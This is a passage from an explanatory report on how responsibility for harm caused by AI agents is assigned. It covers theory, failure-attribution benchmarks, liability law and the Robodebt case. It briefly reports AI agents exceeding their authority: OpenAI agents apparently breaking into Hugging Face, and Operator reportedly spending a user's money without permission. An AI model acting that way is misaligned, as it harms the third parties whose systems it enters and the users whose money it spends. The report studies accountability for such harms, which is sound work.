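The theorem applies only where people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, one agent might assess a claim, another recommend a decision and a clerk make it. The first agent would then adjust its later assessments in response to the clerk's decisions. If those decisions never influenced the agents, the theorem wouldn't apply, however autonomous the agents were.

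An agent's autonomy here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve. The second is the share of the agent's beliefs that nobody could infer from the supervisor's beliefs. If both are 0.9, the agent's autonomy is 0.81.

The proof has three steps. Let *n* be the number of parties in the smallest loop, and *a* the lowest autonomy of any AI agent that belongs to one:

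1. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop. By attributability, nobody else can bear any responsibility for them.
2. Autonomous agents are hard to predict, so no party in the loop can assign such an outcome a probability above 1 − *a*. By foreseeability, no party's share can be larger than that.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

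With three parties, responsibility can be fully assigned only if autonomy is at most about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.8, each party can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so the three together bear at most 0.6 and at least 0.4 stays unassigned. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards can't solve the problem unless they reduce the agents' autonomy. In one example, which uses invented numbers, a trading firm has an autonomy of 0.62, just below the limit for three parties. If this rose to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility would have no owner. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that such tests show only that the model is consistent, not that real systems behave like it.

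### Testing the axioms

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. Nobody else took part, so nobody else can bear any responsibility. But the man could assign the stranger's death a probability of only 1 in 6, so by the foreseeability axiom his share is at most 1/6. At least five-sixths of the responsibility would then belong to no one. This can't be right, because he seems fully responsible.

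The example contains no AI agent and no loop, so neither can cause the contradiction. Foreseeability and completeness conflict whenever an unlikely harm has a single cause. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate allocation always exists below their limit, but their argument assumes that the parties' probabilities add to at least 1, and in the gunman example they don't.

In support of the foreseeability axiom, they cite the legal idea that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability is judged after the harm has happened, whereas foreseeability depends on how likely the harm was beforehand. Once the stranger is dead, it is certain that the gunman killed her, however unlikely her death was when he pulled the trigger. A more plausible axiom would require only that a party could foresee a serious risk. People who knowingly put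 unpredictable agents in charge of something important would usually meet that condition.

The size of the cap also depends on how people describe the outcome. The manager of the insurer with ten million claims a year can't tell which claims its software will get wrong, but he knows roughly how many. With an error rate of 0.5%, his share of the responsibility for any particular error could be at most 0.005, but his share for a yearly total of at least 49,000 errors could be close to 1. The axioms don't determine which description to use.

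Step 2 of the proof seems doubtful as well. It argues that because people can't learn much about the agents' reasoning, they can't think the outcome likely. If a loop of agents and clerks refuses 95% of claims, anyone can predict a refusal with 95% confidence while knowing nothing about how the agents think. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the overall probability of the outcome, but the limit in the theorem leaves it out.

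The theorem also implies that an organisation could remove the gap by adding people who can't predict the result any better, which most people who study the problem of many hands would expect to make things worse. At an autonomy of 0.8, each party in a loop can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so three parties leave 0.4 unassigned, but ten could bear all of it.

Completeness is also open to question. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it by citing a principle of Roman law that every harm open to legal action has a defendant, and by arguing that unassigned responsibility leaves nobody to hold to account. But every harm can have a responsible party without the shares adding up to exactly 1. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility often add up to more than 1, and two people who together murder a third can each be fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite joint and several liability,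 under which a victim can demand full compensation from any one of several defendants, but this seems to count against fixed shares.

They also consider requiring the shares to add up to a lower total. If half were enough, the limit for three parties would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, and the loop with an autonomy of 0.8 would fall within it. Dropping completeness altogether would remove the contradiction, but each party's share would still be capped at 0.2, so the foreseeability axiom is the more serious problem.

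Finally, the model covers only the parties who act while the system is running. It assigns no responsibility for the outcome to the manager who decided to connect two unpredictable agents to a hurried clerk, because the manager is outside the loop. That decision was the most important choice, and the calculation starts after it, as the story of the lorry also starts after its most important choice.

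Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the theorem yet, so it's unclear how Tibebu and Shemtaga would answer these objections. They do suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals, and they accept that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome. The remaining result is close to a quantitative version of Matthias's argument that people can't be responsible for what they can't predict.

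### Finding the agent that failed

All of these measures require knowing what each party did. For a team of AI agents, an investigator has to work this out from a long record of messages, often with a language model's help.

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and co-authors built Who&When, a test of how well methods identify the agent and step responsible for a system's failure. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in each run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. Finding the step is harder than finding the agent because an agent may act many times in a run.

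Du and Chen report that the best methods in the original study named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and three ways of asking it:

| How the model searched the record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 41.8% | 33.7% |

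The best score for steps had more than doubled, while the best score for agents hadn't improved. Newer models may do better. These scores could help an engineer looking for a bug, but they are much too low to justify blaming anyone.

People find the task easier. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs, and at least two agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of the runs from one test and 91.9% of those from a programming test. The programming runs averaged about 120 steps, so this agreement is unlikely to be chance. The low scores on Who&When probably don't mean that the question has no answer, though the failures there may be harder to judge.

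Researchers have since built much larger tests. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the ones that then failed, so they know what went wrong in each. But inserted errors can leave clues that real ones don't, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such clues in Who&When Pro. A simple program that read one message at a time did as well as GPT-4.1 on another test, AFTraj, but only because it was better at spotting inserted errors. It was worse at finding mistakes that agents had made on their own, which are the kind an investigator would face.

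Asking for a single culprit may also be a mistake. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the runs in the original test, an agent assigned to check or coordinate the work had stayed silent through the decisive error, which was attributed to a different agent in the label. By November 2026, *RecordRoute* (2026) listed tests designed for ambiguous cases.

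Identifying the agent that made an error does not by itself establish which party is responsible. If the insurer learns that the weather agent chose the wrong station, it still has to find out whether the vendor set the agent up badly, the developer's model was at fault, or its own staff entered the wrong address.

### Records that nobody can secretly change

Ordinary logs are also weak evidence in a dispute, because the company that keeps them may itself be under suspicion. In Du and Chen's system, Audita, every message between agents would carry its author's digital signature, cite the earlier messages it responds to and state its intended effect. The system would regularly seal the messages in a record that all the parties can check, so nobody could change a message later without the others noticing.

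After an accident, Audita discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. It calculates Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for the rest, and checks the result by rerunning the events without the suspected cause. It also compares each party's actions with a list of duties. It finds a party culpable only if the party breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

In the householder's case, suppose the weather agent had a duty to use the nearest station, and another agent had a duty to check the choice but did nothing. If either had done its duty, the insurer would have paid. Both therefore have a degree of 1, and both would be culpable under Audita. Whether the clerk would also be culpable depends on whether she had a listed duty to check the station.

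Du and Chen tested this on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. They measured how far each method's verdict was from the correct degrees of responsibility, where 0 is a perfect match. A language model asked to name the culprit had an average error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for Audita. The degrees treated as correct came from the same definitions that Audita uses, so the result shows that a language model is a poor substitute for the calculation but doesn't show whether the calculation measures responsibility properly.

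Other results are more persuasive. In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, Audita blamed no one, while the language models blamed someone every time, even though they could answer "none". Forged messages led investigators to blame an innocent party in all 450 tests with unsigned records, but made no difference when messages were signed. Dishonest insiders with valid signatures could still get an innocent agent to actually help cause the harm, and did so in all 600 attempts, but Audita never found that agent culpable, because it had breached no duty.

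The verdict therefore depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. An operator that wrote the list could protect itself by giving the clerk many duties and its managers none. Exact reruns also require models that behave identically each time, and nobody can rerun a clerk's decision to see what she would have done. All the tests used simulations.

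Du and Chen also exclude harms that accumulate without anything going wrong at a particular moment. An insurer that took five minutes from each of ten million claimants could have a perfect signed record of every request. That record would contain no accident to investigate, and no breach unless the insurer had a duty to save claimants' time.

### Designing for more than one responsible party

Mohsen and Naumov suggest dealing with responsibility before anything goes wrong. They define a procedure as having "peer *k*-oversight" if at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible for every harm it can produce. With *k* = 1, there are no responsibility gaps. With *k* = 2, at least two agents had the power to prevent any harm that occurs, so the procedure offers some protection if one of them is faulty or malicious.

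In one example, six factories dump waste one after another into three lakes. Each lake borders four of the factories, and its fish die only if all four dump waste in it. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. If either agent sends one load to each lake, no lake gets more than three loads, because only two of the other agent's factories border each lake. Since each agent could have saved the fish alone, both are responsible if the fish die.

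Mohsen and Naumov proved that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents does too, and that a computer can find one quickly relative to the size of a complete map of the possible decisions. That map grows rapidly, since six decisions with two options each have 64 possible endings and twenty have more than a million. When a short formula, rather than a full map, describes the procedure, Jiang and Naumov's results imply that probably no method can always check quickly for gaps or diffusion.

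This proposal deliberately creates what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion. The two views are compatible if people distinguish what they want before a harm from what they want after it. Beforehand, it's good if several parties could each prevent the harm. Afterwards, each may point to the others, but this is a poor excuse because each could have prevented it alone.

A procedure that ensures someone is responsible for one kind of harm can leave nobody responsible for another. Suppose two reviewers look at each insurance claim in turn, and the insurer pays if either approves. A valid claim fails only if both refuse it, so both are responsible for any wrongful refusal. But if the first reviewer approves a fraudulent claim, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the payment, because the second reviewer might have approved it anyway. If the insurer instead required both approvals, both reviewers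 would be responsible for every fraudulent payment, but nobody would be responsible for some wrongful refusals. The insurer has to decide which mistake matters more, and claimants may disagree.

An agent that can prevent a harm also won't necessarily do so. Two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, the responsibility of AI agents should probably pass to their owners or makers. If it does, and two agents belong to the same insurer, the claimant has only one party to hold responsible.

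## How law and contracts divide liability among developers, vendors and operators

A court can order an insurer to pay without working out how responsible everyone else was. The insurer broke its contract with the householder when the claims agent picked the wrong weather station and the clerk approved the refusal. To win, she has to prove that the policy covered spoiled food, that the storm cut her power and that she lost $250 of food. She doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the software or show that anyone was careless.

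She has no contract with the vendor or the developer, so she would need a different kind of claim against them:

| Defendant | Claim | What she must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer (operator) | Breach of contract | The policy covered her loss | Suing costs a lot compared with 250 dollars |
| Vendor | Negligence | Duty of care, breach, foreseeable loss, causation | Courts rarely find a duty to protect strangers from losing money |
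| Developer | Product liability | A defect that caused her damage | This law mostly covers injury and damaged property |

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The vendor may well have been careless if it never checked that its weather feed picked the nearest station. The loss was also foreseeable, since anyone who tried the feed on a few hundred addresses would have seen wrong stations and could have guessed that the insurer would wrongly refuse claims. To prove causation, the householder has to show that the insurer would have paid if the feed had worked. The vendor will reply that the clerk should have caught the mistake, but that usually just adds another careless party without excusing the vendor, because the vendor could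 predict that insurers' clerks would be hurried.

The hardest part of a negligence claim to establish is the duty of care. Courts in common-law countries readily accept that a company must take care not to injure strangers or damage their property, but they are much more reluctant to find a duty when the stranger has only lost money.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. A developer could therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what its agent did, which is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines. This defence is stronger for a freak accident than for a steady rate of wrongful refusals.

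### Rulings on an operator, a vendor and a user

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline was the operator. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

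A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that American courts will reach the same result. That seems likely where the customer dealt only with the operator and relied on information from its software.

Mobley v. Workday tests whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. American discrimination law covers employers and their "agents", and in July 2024 a federal judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling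 decided whether Workday discriminated, and in November 2026 the law firm Dickinson Wright still described the case only as one a court had allowed to proceed.

If the theory succeeds, it will matter most where many employers rely on one vendor. An applicant who had to sue 100 employers separately would probably sue none of them, and a suit against one employer would not show the pattern across all of them.

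The third case is about whose action it is when an AI agent does something. Perplexity sells a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A district judge granted an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, and an appeals court overturned it on 4 August.

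Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) therefore concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

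The ruling concerns the word "access" in this law and a similar Californian one, so it doesn't establish that users are always liable for what their agents do. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence. The ruling therefore wouldn't settle who pays if the assistant ordered forty kettles instead of four.

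The case isn't over. On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its suit. On 1 December, a judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

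### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, deciding on public benefits, and assessing risks or setting prices in life and health insurance, but not agents that handle claims for spoiled food.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log its own operation and allow human oversight. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An insurer would have trouble arguing that a clerk with a minute and a half per file met this standard. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for standalone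 software to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

Under Article 25, an operator becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For instance, if the insurer started using its claims agent to set health insurance premiums, it would take on all the provider's duties for that use. The vendor would then generally have to give the insurer the technical information it needed, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Vendors therefore have good reason to prohibit this in their terms.

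Regulators enforce these duties with fines. The Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, so she has to look for one in other laws.

### When software is a defective product

The main European candidate for assigning liability is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

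Suppose the householder lives in the EU and buys a new fridge with an AI agent that adjusts the cooling to save electricity. After an update, the agent switches off the cooling overnight and 250 euros' worth of food spoils. She has to prove that the fridge didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, that she lost the food, and that the defect caused the loss. She can claim against the company that made the fridge. If the AI model made the fridge defective, she can also claim against the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a component. Under the old rules she would have got nothing from either company, because the damage was below the 500-euro threshold for property. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that the new directive drops this threshold.

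A householder can't easily show what went wrong inside a model, so the directive makes proof easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume certain facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule against this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
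- It presumes causation if she has established the defect and the damage is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely.

The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, unless the defect is due to software, including updates, under its control. So under the directive, unlike in Matthias's account, a manufacturer that can still update a machine hasn't lost control of it.

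The directive would not cover the refused insurance claim, though. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, and the losses that follow from them, but here the storm spoiled the food and the software only cost the householder money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission, and a European who lost money that way would have to rely on contract or some other law.

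Victims also can't rely on a directive against a private party until their government has made it national law. Five days before the deadline, Ireland hadn't published even a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar rules for software, but won't make its final report until late 2027.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

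The European Commission's second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered claims based on fault. It would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. That could have helped people whose loss isn't an injury or damaged property, such as rejected job applicants. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

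In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She has a point about the number of rules, but the AI Act doesn't provide compensation for harm.

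Italy has acted on its own. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system have been able to use new rules on the disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut. They can also claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer.

### How contracts move the loss

The householder can sue the insurer, but who bears the loss in the end depends largely on what the companies in the supply chain agreed among themselves, usually before anything went wrong.

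Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Other contracts use an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. AI developers often indemnify customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but this doesn't cover an insurer's liability for wrongly refusing policyholders' claims. Most contracts also cap the supplier's liability, often at the past year's fees.

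Suppose the vendor's weather feed causes the insurer to refuse 4,000 valid claims of 250 dollars each. The insurer owed that million dollars anyway, but correcting the refusals costs it another 1.4 million in legal fees, staff time and compensation for the delay. The vendor's contract with the insurer caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or 300,000 dollars, and its contract with the developer makes the vendor solely responsible for errors. The insurer then bears 1.1 million dollars of the extra cost, the vendor 300,000 and the developer nothing, even if the developer's model selected the wrong weather stations.

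If the vendor could have prevented all this by spending 500,000 dollars on testing, the companies as a group would have come out well ahead. But the vendor itself would have saved only 300,000 dollars, so it had a financial reason not to test. The insurer could have offered to pay for the tests or demanded a higher liability cap if it had known about the risk and had enough bargaining power.

Such terms are defensible, however. A developer can't see how thousands of customers use its model, whereas the insurer decides how many files each clerk gets. A small vendor might not be able to sell to insurers if one bad update could bankrupt it. Whether the same clause is sensible in a given case depends on who could have prevented the error most cheaply.

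A contract between companies can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it, but consumers often sign contracts themselves. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The new directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it doesn't forbid terms like JPMorgan's.

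### The Hugging Face attack and the bills that followed

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had both developed and run the agents, so it had no vendor or customer to shift the loss to. It was still unclear what OpenAI was liable for.

Hacking laws mostly require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break in. Treating the agents as OpenAI's tools, as Smith treated Perplexity's assistant, doesn't establish intent. A negligence claim wouldn't require intent and would depend on whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, watched them closely enough and reacted in time. The European directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it.

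By November, Dickinson Wright had counted two lawsuits against OpenAI. The nonprofit LASST had sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was contesting LASST's claims.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close the gap over intention. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such operators and developers.

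The bill, which is separate from the AI AGENT Act that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, was still pending on 9 November. If it passes, companies could still use contracts to shift some of the civil damages between them, but an executive could not transfer a prison sentence to a customer this way. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the householder.

An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would go further by letting people bring product liability claims over AI systems in federal court. Hawley introduced it with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. Mondaq reports that developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn. Operators could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. This would shift losses towards developers, the opposite effect of contract terms such as "solely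 responsible".

### Harms too small to sue over

Most of these rules depend on somebody suing. Suppose the householder would need ten hours to pursue the insurer for 250 dollars, and values her time at 24 dollars an hour. The court charges a 75-dollar fee, which she gets back if she wins. She would end up 10 dollars better off if she won and 315 dollars worse off if she lost. Even with a 90% chance of winning, she would lose 22.50 dollars on average by suing. An insurer that wrongly refused 50,000 such claims in a year, and paid only the one claimant in ten who complained, would keep 11.25 million dollars.

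A class action deals with this by combining the claims. If one suit for all 50,000 claimants costs $2 million, each claimant's share is $40. Victims of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised false benefit debts, and renters in the RealPage cases got compensation this way. All EU countries now have some form of collective suit for consumers, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the United States, companies can often prevent class actions by requiring customers to arbitrate individually.

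Class actions work best when the software made the same error in every case, for example by using a faulty weather feed. If it made 50,000 unrelated mistakes, the court might have to review each file separately, which would remove most of the savings from combining the claims. Someone also has to discover that the refusals are connected.

Joint and several liability, which the European directive allows, helps when the victim knows which parties harmed her but one of them can't pay. Whichever party pays her in full can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the fridge agent starts a fire that does 100,000 euros of damage, and a court finds the fridge maker 70% at fault and the developer 30%. If the maker is bankrupt, the householder can collect the whole sum from the developer, which then loses the 70,000 euros that the maker should have paid. That may be hard on the developer, but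 otherwise the householder would bear that loss despite having done nothing wrong.

Market-share liability lets victims recover damages when they can't tell which company harmed them. The Supreme Court of California introduced it in 1980 for DES, a drug that many women took during pregnancy and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer they sued in proportion to its share of the market, unless the company could prove it hadn't made those pills.

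Something similar could happen if several vendors' fraud tools sent warnings to a database that all insurers used, and the database didn't record which tool had sent each one. Market share would be a poor measure of the harm each vendor caused if some tools made more mistakes than others. Suppose a vendor with half the market has caused 50 million dollars of a total harm of 100 million, and then halves its error rate. The total falls to 75 million and the vendor's half of the liability falls to 37.5 million, so it saves 12.5 million dollars by preventing 25 million dollars of harm. Courts have rarely divided liability by market share outside the DES cases, and it would be simpler to make the database record the source of each warning.

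Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to pay victims. A vendor with a million dollars can't compensate people for 12.5 million dollars of wrongful refusals, but its insurer could. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the software and charge careless vendors more, although it would have little past data to set the price. The panel that Keith reports on discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which each American nuclear operator must buy insurance and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than one policy covers. That proposal was for catastrophes, whereas insurance against everyday errors would be closer to compulsory car insurance.

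None of these tools would compensate claimants for the five minutes each spent photographing receipts. The law and the policy both allow the insurer to request evidence, so it has broken no duty to the claimants. Combining ten million claims wouldn't help because none of them has legal merit, and a liability insurer pays only when its client is liable.

A regulator can act without an injured claimant. The FTC can act against unfair business practices that cause substantial injury, and since 1980 its policy has been that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The FTC also has to show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm and that benefits didn't outweigh it. American insurers answer mainly to state regulators, which have their own rules on fair claims handling and could limit what insurers ask for.

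But regulators often learn about problems from complaints, and few people complain about losing five minutes. An insurance regulator could avoid relying on complaints by requiring large insurers to measure and report how much of a claimant's time a typical claim takes.

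## Two benefit programmes and who answered for them

People are more likely to complain when a government demands thousands of dollars they don't owe than when they lose five minutes. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands made such demands for years, despite objections from recipients, lawyers and their own staff. Official inquiries have since documented both programmes in detail, including how far the decisions could be considered correct and who answered for them.

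### How an average became a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but employers reported them to the tax office for the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began using software to compare the two. People later called the scheme Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

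1. The software took a person's earnings for the year from tax records.
2. It divided them evenly among the fortnights of that year.
3. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had reported correctly.
5. If they didn't, the department demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose the full benefit is 500 Australian dollars a fortnight. The first 100 dollars of earnings don't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (The real rules were similar but more complicated.) A woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job. She claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, so her average is

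26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

Someone who earned 1,000 dollars in a fortnight would be entitled to 500 − 0.5 × 900 = 50 dollars. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in all. The department routinely added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to 6,435 dollars, although she owes nothing.

Her average is correctly calculated as 1,000 dollars, but the mistake is to treat it as what she earned in every fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year, but The Conversation reports that almost nobody with earnings in this group had a completely stable income. Most unemployed people and students also received payments for only part of the year.

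The result also depended on the dates the employer gave. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* explains that the software often spread earnings over the period of employment in the tax records. The woman would have had no debt if her employer had given the right dates, but if it had given the whole year, she would have had to disprove the debt with old payslips, in some cases from five years earlier.

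Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but usually as a last resort, after they had looked for better evidence from the recipient and the employer. Robodebt used averaging without that search. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year, whereas the plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. A whistleblower said that staff weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people had already provided.

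The government eventually refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each, and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost 11,500 dollars from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The inquiry also knew of several people who died by suicide after the department claimed they owed it money.

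### What became of the warnings

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that using averages in this way might not be lawful. According to the Royal Commission, the minister, Scott Morrison, was also warned in a briefing in February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. He authorised the two departments to develop the plan further.

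The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, then told two officials at Social Services that the revised plan wouldn't involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the Cabinet submission and added a statement that the way the government assessed income wouldn't change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March 2015. By then the two officials must have known that the plan did involve averaging, but they had come to accept Human Services' view that this was no different in principle from the old practice of using it as a last resort.

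A pilot suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. But senior managers measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved, and the scheme was doing well on both. This was much like the normalisation of deviance at NASA, except that the warnings about the scheme came before its launch as well as after it.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. The department paused the scheme in January 2017. The anti-corruption investigation found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

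Individual appeals didn't stop it either. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his rulings, and it kept making new decisions in the same way. An appeal would have led to a published decision, but the original rulings stayed private and helped only the people who had brought the cases.

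In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts based on averages alone, about five years after the first legal advice.

### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit monthly, in advance, and the tax authority checks their entitlement after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year.

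Suppose a year of childcare costs 12,000 euros, the benefit covers 90%, and the mother should pay the other 1,200. She has proof that she paid 1,000 of that. If the authority had based the benefit on the 11,800 euros of payments she could prove, she would have been entitled to 10,620 euros and would have had to return 180. Under the all-or-nothing rule she had to return the entire 10,800 euros, 60 times as much. The money had already gone to the childminder. The authority also refused standard payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, which pushed many of them deeper into debt.

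The authority sometimes acted against whole groups. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 parents who had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of fraud. It didn't first establish whether each parent had done anything wrong.

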